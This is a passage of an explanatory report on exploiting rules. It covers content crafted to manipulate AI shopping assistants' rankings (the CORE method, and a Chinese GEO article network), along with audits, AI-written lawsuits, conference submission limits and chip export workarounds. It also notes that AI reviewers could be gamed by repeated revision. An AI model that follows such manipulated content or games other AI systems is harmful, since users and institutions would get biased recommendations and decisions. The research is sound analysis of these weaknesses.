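The advantage was less secure than it looks from these figures. Kong and colleagues had tuned CORE partly on ChatGPT's rankings, which helps explain its success there. On Gemini, when prices were equal, CORE came first 83% of the time with the links in random order but less than 30% of the time in either of two fixed orders. Claude, which received the text directly, ranked CORE's pages last on average and most often ranked the plain one first. The researchers supplied the links, so the experiment doesn't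 show that an assistant would have found these pages by itself.

They also tested a simple defence, an automatic checker that compared the numbers in each product description with the product's specifications. It flagged all 80 pages from another method, which added statistics, many of them invented, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". Moving flagged pages to the bottom kept them out of first place. But the checker flagged only one page from CORE, the stronger exploit, and with a competitor removed, CORE's share of first places on ChatGPT rose from 82.5% to 86.3%.

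Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial operation of this kind in China in *GEOHunter*. They paid for two articles about a fictitious company and traced the accounts that published them to a network of at least 1,985 accounts with some 466,000 promotional articles. The accounts looked like news outlets or experts, but the typical one had nine followers on the video site Bilibili. Their articles were written for machines, with titles phrased as shoppers' questions and text that listed the client first.

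The researchers then asked nine AI assistants such questions. The network's accounts had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 20% if it includes every cited page that named a client, though some of those pages were honest coverage. In a larger set of questions, answers named the client 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time. These figures don't prove that the articles worked, because clients that published more did not appear in more answers.

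The network changed its methods after a national television programme showed in March 2026 that one such service could get a fictitious product recommended within days. Ranked lists fell from 50% of the network's articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while articles built around shoppers' questions became more common. The number of active accounts did not fall. One bicycle brand's campaign kept using ranked lists until the start of September, then switched within days to articles that called such rankings misleading and offered the brand's "real" position. The switch coincided with a regulator's bulletin against GEO, but Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the network was evading the regulator or its clients wanted something different.

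Some exploits may stop working even if no one fixes them. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) followed daily AI answers for 90 days and concluded that the pages they cite depend partly on retrieval systems that change from week to week. These changes make paying for generative engine optimization (GEO) less reliable, but they can also drop an honest business from the answers just as suddenly.

### Honest sites caught by updates

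Google can act quickly because it doesn't have to hear from the people it affects, some of whom have done nothing wrong. Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, warns that any update may cause "collateral damage". Google doesn't publish a list of the sites it demotes, so nobody outside the company can count the honest ones.

Even a good classifier can harm many honest sites. Suppose 5% of a million sites are spam, and a classifier catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 50,000 spam sites and 9,500 honest sites, so about one flagged site in six is honest. The detector built by He and Govindan wrongly flagged only about 0.12% of human-written sites. One of these hosts the Bible, because detectors tend to mistake text that language models have memorised for text the models generated.

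When Google's staff penalise a site by hand, the company tells the owner, who can fix the problem and ask for another review. An owner whose site drops in the rankings after an automatic update gets no notice, no reasons and no way to appeal. Google opened a feedback form after the March 2024 changes, but the form was not a way to get a decision reviewed. Handling individual appeals would need staff, who could soon have more cases than they could read.

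Automatic penalties can last long after a site's owner has fixed the problem. In its early years, Penguin reassessed sites only when Google ran it again. An owner who removed bad links just after the October 2014 run had to wait until September 2016 for the next one. Google then made Penguin part of its continuous ranking system. Faster updates can also help owners who have fixed their sites.

Google's freedom to act alone also has limits. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the site reputation policy unfairly demotes news publishers that carry pages from commercial partners. If Google had to give every demoted publisher detailed reasons, honest owners could correct mistakes sooner, but spammers would learn how they had been detected.

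## Audits and inspections when filings multiply

Google's software can check every page it lists, but a tax office can't read every return closely, so it audits a sample and relies on penalties to deter everyone else from cheating. Courts and scientific conferences have to consider everything they receive. AI puts pressure on both arrangements because it makes filings quick to write, while someone still has to spend time reading them.

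### Deterrence by sampling

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people weigh what they gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Suppose a cheat gains g, the chance of inspection is p, and a cheat who is inspected loses F, including any repayment. Cheating loses money on average if pF is greater than g.

An office that inspects 10,000 of one million filings inspects 1% of them, so a penalty above $50,000 is enough to deter a false claim worth $500. If filings rise to ten million and the office still inspects 10,000, it inspects only 0.1% of them, and the penalty has to exceed $500,000. Few people could pay that, and a court would probably refuse to impose it for a $500 false claim.

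Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to tax in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). In their model, a taxpayer who hides a dollar of income saves tax at rate t but pays a penalty at rate s on that dollar if an audit finds it, which happens with probability p. A taxpayer who cares only about money will hide some income whenever ps is less than t. Under American law, someone who commits civil tax fraud owes the tax plus 75%, so s is 1.75t, and p would have to exceed 57% to deter everyone. The actual audit rate is below 1%, yet most people pay most of what they owe.

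Employers and banks report much of people's income to the tax office. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the authorities chose at random for a thorough audit. Evasion was close to zero for income that someone else had reported, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer had reported. AI is likely to help cheats most with self-reported income, because the tax office has no independent record to compare with the return.

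More inspection deters misconduct, though less than the formula might suggest. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken reports an experiment with village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut the share of spending that went missing by eight percentage points.

### Fewer auditors for American tax returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, audits a small and shrinking share of returns. The table shows IRS figures by the year in which people earned the income. It ends at 2021 because the agency normally has three years to audit a return, so figures for later years will still rise.

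| Share of returns audited | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individuals | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Individuals with income of $10 million or more | 9.5% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Companies with assets of $20 billion or more | 71.6% | 62.5% | 35.9% |

The number of individual returns grew by 7% between 2015 and 2021, while the number audited fell by 42%. If the IRS had audited as many returns for 2021 as for 2015, the audit rate would have been 0.54%, so most of the decline in the rate came from doing fewer audits.

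The IRS has since lost many of its auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* summarises a report by the agency's official watchdog. The number of staff who audit returns and collect debts fell from 27,217 in the 2024 fiscal year to 17,517 in January 2026. The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in 2025 than in 2024. According to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*, about a third of revenue agents, who examine taxpayers' financial records, have left. WNYC's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* reports that audits of partnerships fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025.

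IRS revenue from audits fell from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion in a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026), although total tax collections reached a record $5.3 trillion. The watchdog expects the effects of the staffing cuts to become clearer over time. If taxpayers respond to a lower risk of audit by paying less, the government will eventually also lose tax that they would once have paid without being audited.

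AI did not cause this decline, but the decline leaves the IRS less able to deter any cheating that AI adds. Halving the number of inspections reduces deterrence as much as doubling the number of filings. AI can't increase the number of tax returns much, since most people file one a year, but it can add doubtful deductions to each return, which gives auditors more to check.

The agency can run some checks on everybody by computer. The IRS's *Compliance presence* reports that in fiscal year 2025 the agency closed 987,460 cases in which a return didn't match what employers, banks and others had reported. It closed about half as many audits, 497,621. Matching keeps up as the number of returns grows, provided someone other than the taxpayer supplies the data.

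### Lawsuits without lawyers

American federal courts provide some of the best measurements of a surge linked to AI. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, leaving out prisoners' cases. They also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) a year, including some written by lawyers.

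| | Before AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases without a lawyer on at least one side | 23,210 a year | 27,370 | 31,478 | 41,490 |
| Share of all civil cases | about 11% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Sampled complaints with AI-written text | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.5% |

The 2026 count had reached 29,323 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The detector flagged 18% of complaints from early that year.

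Other details point to AI. The growth came from people who chose to sue, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. It was concentrated in cases where much of the work is writing a clear account of events, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and was almost absent from patent and securities cases. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before AI. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI was the cause, because everyone gained access to the tools at about the same time, which left no comparison group.

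It is less clear whether quality fell. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards, and the litigants won under 1% in both periods. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) compared complaints within the AI period and found a larger difference. Courts dismissed 61.1% of those that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others, although the ones that looked AI-written cited far more legal authorities.

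The two results are compatible. Cohen-Sasson estimates that AI accounts for about 14% of the complaints that people wrote without a standard court form. If those complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail, they raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point. The gap doesn't prove that AI weakened anyone's case, since people with weaker cases may be more likely to use it.

The courts' workload has grown faster than the number of cases. Each motion, response or order adds an entry to a case's official record. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries per court in their first six months than before AI, because there were more cases and each generated more paperwork. Cases with lawyers on both sides also generated more paperwork. Courts were finishing self-represented cases as quickly as before, so judges and their staff have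 apparently handled the extra work so far. They can't do so indefinitely, because only Congress can add federal judges.

More lawsuits may also mean that more people can use rights they already had. Among the self-represented cases that ended within six months, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. A settlement often gives the person suing at least part of what they wanted, and many of these people might never have filed without AI. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, an essay by someone who worked at a Minneapolis firm that defends clients against lawsuits, says AI gives people who can't afford a lawyer the language to be heard. It also reports that the firm was receiving longer complaints that looked professional but were legally unsound.

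Levy is unsure how much people have gained. He says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that access seems to have gone up but that it is still "very, very, very rare" for someone without a lawyer to win. Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that some federal judges want courts to change how they manage cases rather than restrict these litigants' access.

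### A conference receives twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. For 2027, STOC lists 1,665, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 its committee had thought reasonable to expect. Submissions grew by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two related conferences, and tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

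The committee blames AI for the increase, saying it makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The evidence for AI's role is weaker than for the courts, because it consists mainly of the timing and researchers' own experience. The increase also doesn't prove that the papers are worse. The committee expects many more mediocre ones, but Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI is increasingly often as good as papers at major conferences. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027. Even a lower acceptance rate wouldn't necessarily show that the papers were worse, because it might only reflect the fixed number of talks the programme can hold.

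STOC changed its rules before receiving submissions. Under its call for papers, nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, and authors can no longer be anonymous. They must post each paper publicly, disclose any substantial use of AI, and record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes about the work.

Authors spend far more time on the talks than the committee does. Watching all 1,665 talks would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch them, and allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because its talk is poor. An author must present the talk in person, so someone who submits a proof they don't understand at least has to learn to explain it.

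This could also hurt a good mathematician who speaks poorly or knows little English. Naming authors may lead reviewers to favour famous ones, although the committee argues that it makes conflicts of interest easier to avoid. STOC calls the rules experiments, but no comparison group used the old rules this year, so it will be hard to tell how many papers the new rules kept away.

### Comments from people who never wrote them

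American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they change a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of them in support of the repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student used simple software to submit another 7.7 million opposing it, under invented names.

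This happened before modern language models, so mass filing doesn't depend on AI. But many of the comments repeated the same phrases, which made them easier to detect. AI can write every comment differently. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), the student Max Weiss described submitting 1,001 AI-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of the 1,810 received. He later told the agency and withdrew them. In a separate test, people who tried to tell such comments from human ones did no better than guessing.

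Fake comments do less harm if officials look for new facts and arguments rather than count how many people agree. A thousand versions of one argument then deserve no more weight than one. But officials still have to find the useful comments among the rest. The commission voted for repeal in December 2017, more than three years before the Attorney General published the findings.

### Choosing what to inspect

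Inspectors can catch more false filings with the same number of inspections by using software to pick the most suspicious ones. Suppose 2% of ten million filings are false, and a *risk score* puts half of the false ones among the riskiest 5%. If inspectors choose all their 10,000 cases from those 500,000 filings, half of the false filings have a 2% chance of inspection and the other half have none. The average chance for a false filing is then 1%, the same as before the number of filings rose tenfold.

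A cheat who knows how the score works can stay out of that group and run no risk. Someone could learn how it works by submitting many slightly different filings and seeing which ones inspectors question, much as the CORE method did with AI shopping assistants. A benefits office that replies within days would give much faster feedback than a tax office.

Random audits help against this. If inspectors use 2,000 of their 10,000 inspections to check the other 9.5 million filings at random, each of those filings has about a 0.02% chance of being inspected, which will deter hardly anyone. But if a new trick appears in 1% of those filings, inspectors will see about 20 examples, enough to recognise a pattern and update the score. The IRS also combines random sampling with computerised screening.

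The cost of an audit also affects who gets one. The IRS audited 0.7% of 2021 returns that claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, compared with 0.2% of returns with incomes between $200,000 and $500,000. It does nearly all audits of the credit by post, which is cheap for the agency but can be hard on someone without an accountant. If an office responds to a surge in filings by choosing the quickest cases to check, it may neglect the schemes that cost the most.

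### Fees, limits and identity checks

A fee can stop people from filing large numbers of weak claims. A claim with a 1% chance of winning $500 is worth $5 on average, so a $10 fee makes it unprofitable, while someone with an 80% chance would still file. But the federal courts already charge $405 to start a lawsuit, about twice the median fee in state courts, and filings surged anyway. A much higher fee would shut out poor people with good cases unless the courts waived it for them.

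Limits per person work when a few people file a great deal. ICLR allows 20 papers per author, but only one from "new authors", who have never published at a major conference in the field. This stops a newcomer from flooding the conference with AI-written papers, but it also stops a newcomer who has written two good papers from submitting both. Limits would do little for the courts, since Cohen-Sasson found that AI-written complaints were more likely than others to come from apparent first-time filers. A court would also need a strong reason to refuse someone a second lawsuit just because they had already filed one.

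Identity checks make both limits and penalties more effective. Suppose one person files 100 false claims worth $500 each, and the office inspects 0.1% of filings. The chance that it inspects at least one of the claims is about 9.5%. If the claims are in 100 invented names, the office may find one and still not know about the other 99. If it can link them, it can recover all $50,000. A penalty of about $5,300 per claim, including repayment, would then be enough to deter the scheme, compared with $500,000 per claim if the office had to catch each one separately.

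An identity check would also have stopped many of the fake comments in 2017. But it can exclude people without the right documents and frighten off employees who want to criticise their employer. An agency could accept anonymous comments for the facts they contain and require proof of identity only when it pays money or counts supporters.

### AI reviewers

Institutions can also use AI to read faster. In the best trial so far, an AI system commented on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for ICLR 2025, pointing out vague or mistaken remarks (Thakkar et al., 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, and they adopted more than 12,000 of the suggestions. The revised reviews were longer and more informative. But the system gave reviewers extra work, so the trial provides little evidence about whether AI can help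 them review three times as many papers.

Some conferences now let AI do more. The 2027 edition of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, gives authors an AI-written review along with the human ones, according to its *Call for Papers*. STOC lets reviewers use AI if the authors agree, but people remain responsible for every decision. If an AI reviewer decided alone, authors could game it by revising their drafts until the same model approved them.

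Courts have less freedom to experiment. Shah and Levy note that current guidance forbids federal judges to use AI to draft opinions, while people who file lawsuits face no such limit. They suggest relaxing that rule, sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or creating a new lower court in which AI does most of the initial sorting, though appeals would still need human judges.

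## Exploits that move between jurisdictions

A court or tax office can change the rules for everyone who files with it, but a company that dislikes one country's rules can often arrange its business so that another country's apply. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) describes how Apple avoided tax on billions of dollars of profit by exploiting differences between American and Irish law. When Irish officials cracked down, Apple moved its strategy to Jersey.

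### Why companies don't always choose the weakest law

*Regulatory Arbitrage* (Fleischer, 2010) analyses this kind of planning. The term means restructuring a deal to get better legal treatment while leaving its economic substance much the same. *Jurisdictional* arbitrage exploits differences in law between places, as Apple did. *Categorical* arbitrage exploits differences in how one legal system treats similar things, as Uber did when it classed its drivers as contractors rather than employees.

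Differences between jurisdictions' rules persist even when many companies exploit them. When traders buy something where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, the two prices converge. Partnoy (2019) points out in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulatory arbitrage has no such effect. A thousand companies can move to Bermuda to save tax without raising Bermuda's tax rate, so the saving lasts until somebody changes the law.

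Fleischer lists five limits on the practice: legal constraints such as anti-avoidance doctrines, transaction costs, lawyers' concern for their reputation, ethics, and the political damage from seeking favourable treatment. Transaction costs include finding the opportunity, bargaining, and guarding against partners who know more than they disclose. Fleischer considers the professional and ethical limits almost trivial in practice.

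AI mainly lowers the cost of search and advice. Suppose a small company could save $40,000 a year in tax by moving its legal home abroad, but would have to spend $15,000 a year on an office and accounts there. If advice costs $100,000, the move takes four years to pay for itself. If AI cuts the cost of advice to $5,000, the move pays for itself in about ten weeks. But if investors trust the foreign courts less and demand an extra $30,000 a year for the risk, the move loses money even with free advice.

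Other limits also have little to do with advice. Pollman notes that laws come in bundles, so a company that wants one country's tax rate may also have to accept its courts, investors and supply of skilled workers. Public anger can also hurt a company. London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence in 2017, partly because companies in the group had used software to evade officials elsewhere. A little-known small business has less to fear from bad publicity, so cheap advice could make more difference to it.

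Very few documented cases show AI tools helping firms or people choose a jurisdiction. Fratrič and colleagues' program rediscovered the Dutch sandwich, but only in a small model of the law that the researchers had prepared for the purpose. People devised the best-known schemes for shifting profits and getting round chip controls. However, companies rarely publish their tax plans, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody uses AI this way.

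### Waiting for the last country

Suppose ten countries have the same loophole and a company can use any of them. If nine close it, the company can still go to the tenth. Assume that each country takes two years on average to act, independently of the others, and that the delays are exponential, like the search times in the earlier calculation. The first country then acts after an average of 2/10 of a year, the next takes another 2/9, and so on until the last one left takes a further two years. The average wait for all ten is

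2 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 5.9 years.

After two years, about six of the ten countries will have acted, but the chance that all ten have is only 1%. With 20 countries, the average time until all have acted is 7.2 years. If AI helped every country act twice as fast, all ten would still take an average of 2.9 years to act, longer than the average for one country at the original pace.

Real countries do not act independently. They may copy a neighbour's law or agree on a common date, which shortens the wait for the last one to act. But as other countries close the loophole, the last haven attracts the business they have turned away, so it has more reason to hold out.

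Sometimes a loophole loses its value before anyone closes it. The music-sharing service Kazaa started in the Netherlands. After litigation there, its founders sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had no copyright law. Legal services such as iTunes eventually overtook Kazaa and its rivals.

### Thirteen years of work on profit shifting

Multinationals have used schemes such as the Dutch sandwich to shift profits to low-tax countries. In 2013 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the G20 group of large economies began a joint project against profit shifting. Two years later the OECD published 15 recommended actions and estimated that governments were losing $100–240 billion a year, or 4–10% of their corporate tax revenue.

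The project's early effect seems to have been small. In *Global profit shifting, 1975–2019*, Wier and Zucman (2022) estimated that the share of multinational profits booked in tax havens stayed at around 37% from 2015 to 2019. That share might have risen without the project.

In October 2021 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals. Suppose a group books $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring some deductions, the group owes another $10 million. The low-tax country can collect this through a *domestic top-up tax*. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it under the *income inclusion rule*. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the *undertaxed profits rule*. A haven that refuses to join therefore gives up revenue without saving the group any tax, so the other countries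 don't have to wait for it to join.

Most EU countries, Britain and several others began applying the tax in 2024. That January the OECD estimated that it would raise $155–192 billion a year worldwide. There has been little time to check this forecast. Grant Thornton notes that the first filings, for 2024, were due as early as June 2026, about 13 years after the project began.

By then, American groups had gained an exemption from much of the system. The United States had threatened a "revenge tax" in response to foreign taxes it considered unfair, Accounting Times reports. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exclude groups with American parent companies from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, on the grounds that American law already taxed their profits adequately (Mayer Brown, 2026). In January 2026 the OECD announced that the 147 countries in its tax partnership had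 accepted a package that includes this exemption.

The exemption applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, and Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reported that no other country had qualified for it by 5 January. Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups, but if a haven doesn't levy one, other countries can no longer collect the difference from them. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but calculates it on profits pooled across countries, so high taxes paid in Germany can offset low taxes elsewhere.

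In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges still prefer the agreement to abandoning the tax. The agreement also provides for a later review of whether the system treats all countries fairly.

Finding loopholes faster would have changed little here, because governments already understood the main schemes. They spent most of the time agreeing on what to do, and even after 2021 one powerful country could reopen the agreement.

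### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The United States writes its own export controls on AI chips, so it doesn't need 147 countries to agree. In October 2022 it began requiring a licence to sell chips to China if they exceeded two thresholds. The first was a *total processing performance* (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is the number of operations a chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for the chip's links to other chips.

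The chipmaker Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 chip to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China as the A800. News of the A800 came a month after the rule, and about ten weeks after the government told Nvidia by letter that the A100 would need a licence. The H800, a slowed version of the faster H100, followed in 2023.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, dropped the link-speed test. It added a limit on *performance density* (TPP divided by chip area) to "preempt future workarounds". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says officials may have worried about Chinese companies combining many weaker chips. A lower TPP limit alone would also have covered gaming chips, which officials did not want to control.

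According to Export Compliance Daily, the new lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside both groups. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

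| Route | In use | First closed | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower links (A800, H800) | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| A chip just below the new limits (H20) | Early 2024 | April 2025 | Just over a year |
| Renting chips abroad | By March 2023 | November 2026 | At least 44 months |

The redesigned chips sold to Chinese buyers were weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 was six times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. The controls therefore limited what China could buy legally even while Nvidia was designing around them. But when the United States closed a gap, Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought. In December 2024, more than a year after the United States stopped H800 sales to China, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model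 on 2,048 of those chips.

The government also changed what it restricted. In July 2025 it said it would license the H20 after all. That December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption against such sales with case-by-case review, nine months after the government had restricted the much weaker H20. Sellers must have an American laboratory test the chips, and can ship no more than half as many to China as to American customers.

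### Renting what a company can't buy

In the first two workarounds, Nvidia changed the chip to put it in a different legal class. Cloud rental relied on a difference between jurisdictions instead. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could rent time on one abroad. News reports described Chinese companies renting restricted chips as early as March 2023.

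The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, which would have limited how many were available to rent. In May 2025, after industry and allied countries protested, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework.

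That left companies unsure whether they still had to follow a 2023 rule requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The bureau did not clarify that the rule still applied until 31 May 2026, Hogan Lovells reports. Even then, data centres that had received chips without the right licence could keep using them until further notice. The House of Representatives had meanwhile voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the rental gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

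Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (roughly 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it just by splitting one cluster between two buildings. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

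The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary judged these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. Smugglers may try a country that isn't on the list, a gap that the restriction on data centres doesn't have.

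The bureau can issue export rules without consulting the public first. It filed this one on 16 November and put it into force three days later, with comments open until January. The procedure therefore took up little of the 44 months, most of which successive governments spent deciding whether and how to restrict rental.

The rule seems to be having an effect. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since November. The firm expects Chinese laboratories to train models at home and run them abroad. It also says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, and better drafting won't stop people who are already willing to break the law.

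Companies are also adapting to the new wording. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to check whether regulators might count them together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese-headquartered customers. A Chinese company that rented 700 H200s at each of ten unlinked data centres might stay below the limit at every site. But it would struggle to train one large model across them, so this workaround would be much less useful than the old one.

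### When one country is enough

The chip rule can reach data centres in Malaysia or Brazil because makers of advanced chips almost everywhere depend on American technology. In the ten-country example, if one particular country can close the loophole for everyone, the average wait falls from 5.9 years to two years. If any of the ten can do it, the average falls to about ten weeks.

A large market can have similar power over companies that want to sell there. When the leading AI providers all need European customers, a European rule about their models could also protect people elsewhere, if offering one version worldwide is cheaper than offering several. But companies can often treat customers differently by region. Before the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion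 users outside Europe, which put those users under weaker privacy laws.

Many scholars recommend making countries' laws more alike, which leaves companies fewer differences to exploit. But identical laws have the same weakness as the ten banks' shared model, because one exploit works everywhere. Varied rules protect against this when people have to use the law where they live. A trick that inflates housing benefit in Denmark won't work in Portugal if the Portuguese rules are different, so a model that shares it with Portuguese users does no harm.

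Variety among laws helps much less when a company can choose the country. Suppose each law has a 10% chance of containing a certain kind of gap. If ten countries share the same law, the chance that a company can find the gap in at least one of them is 10%. If each country writes its own law independently, the chance is about 65%, because the company needs only one law with the gap.

A shared minimum standard can reduce this danger without making all laws identical. Under the 2021 tax deal, countries keep their own rates and most of their own rules. The common top-up tax applies only when a large multinational group pays less than 15% tax on its profits in a country.
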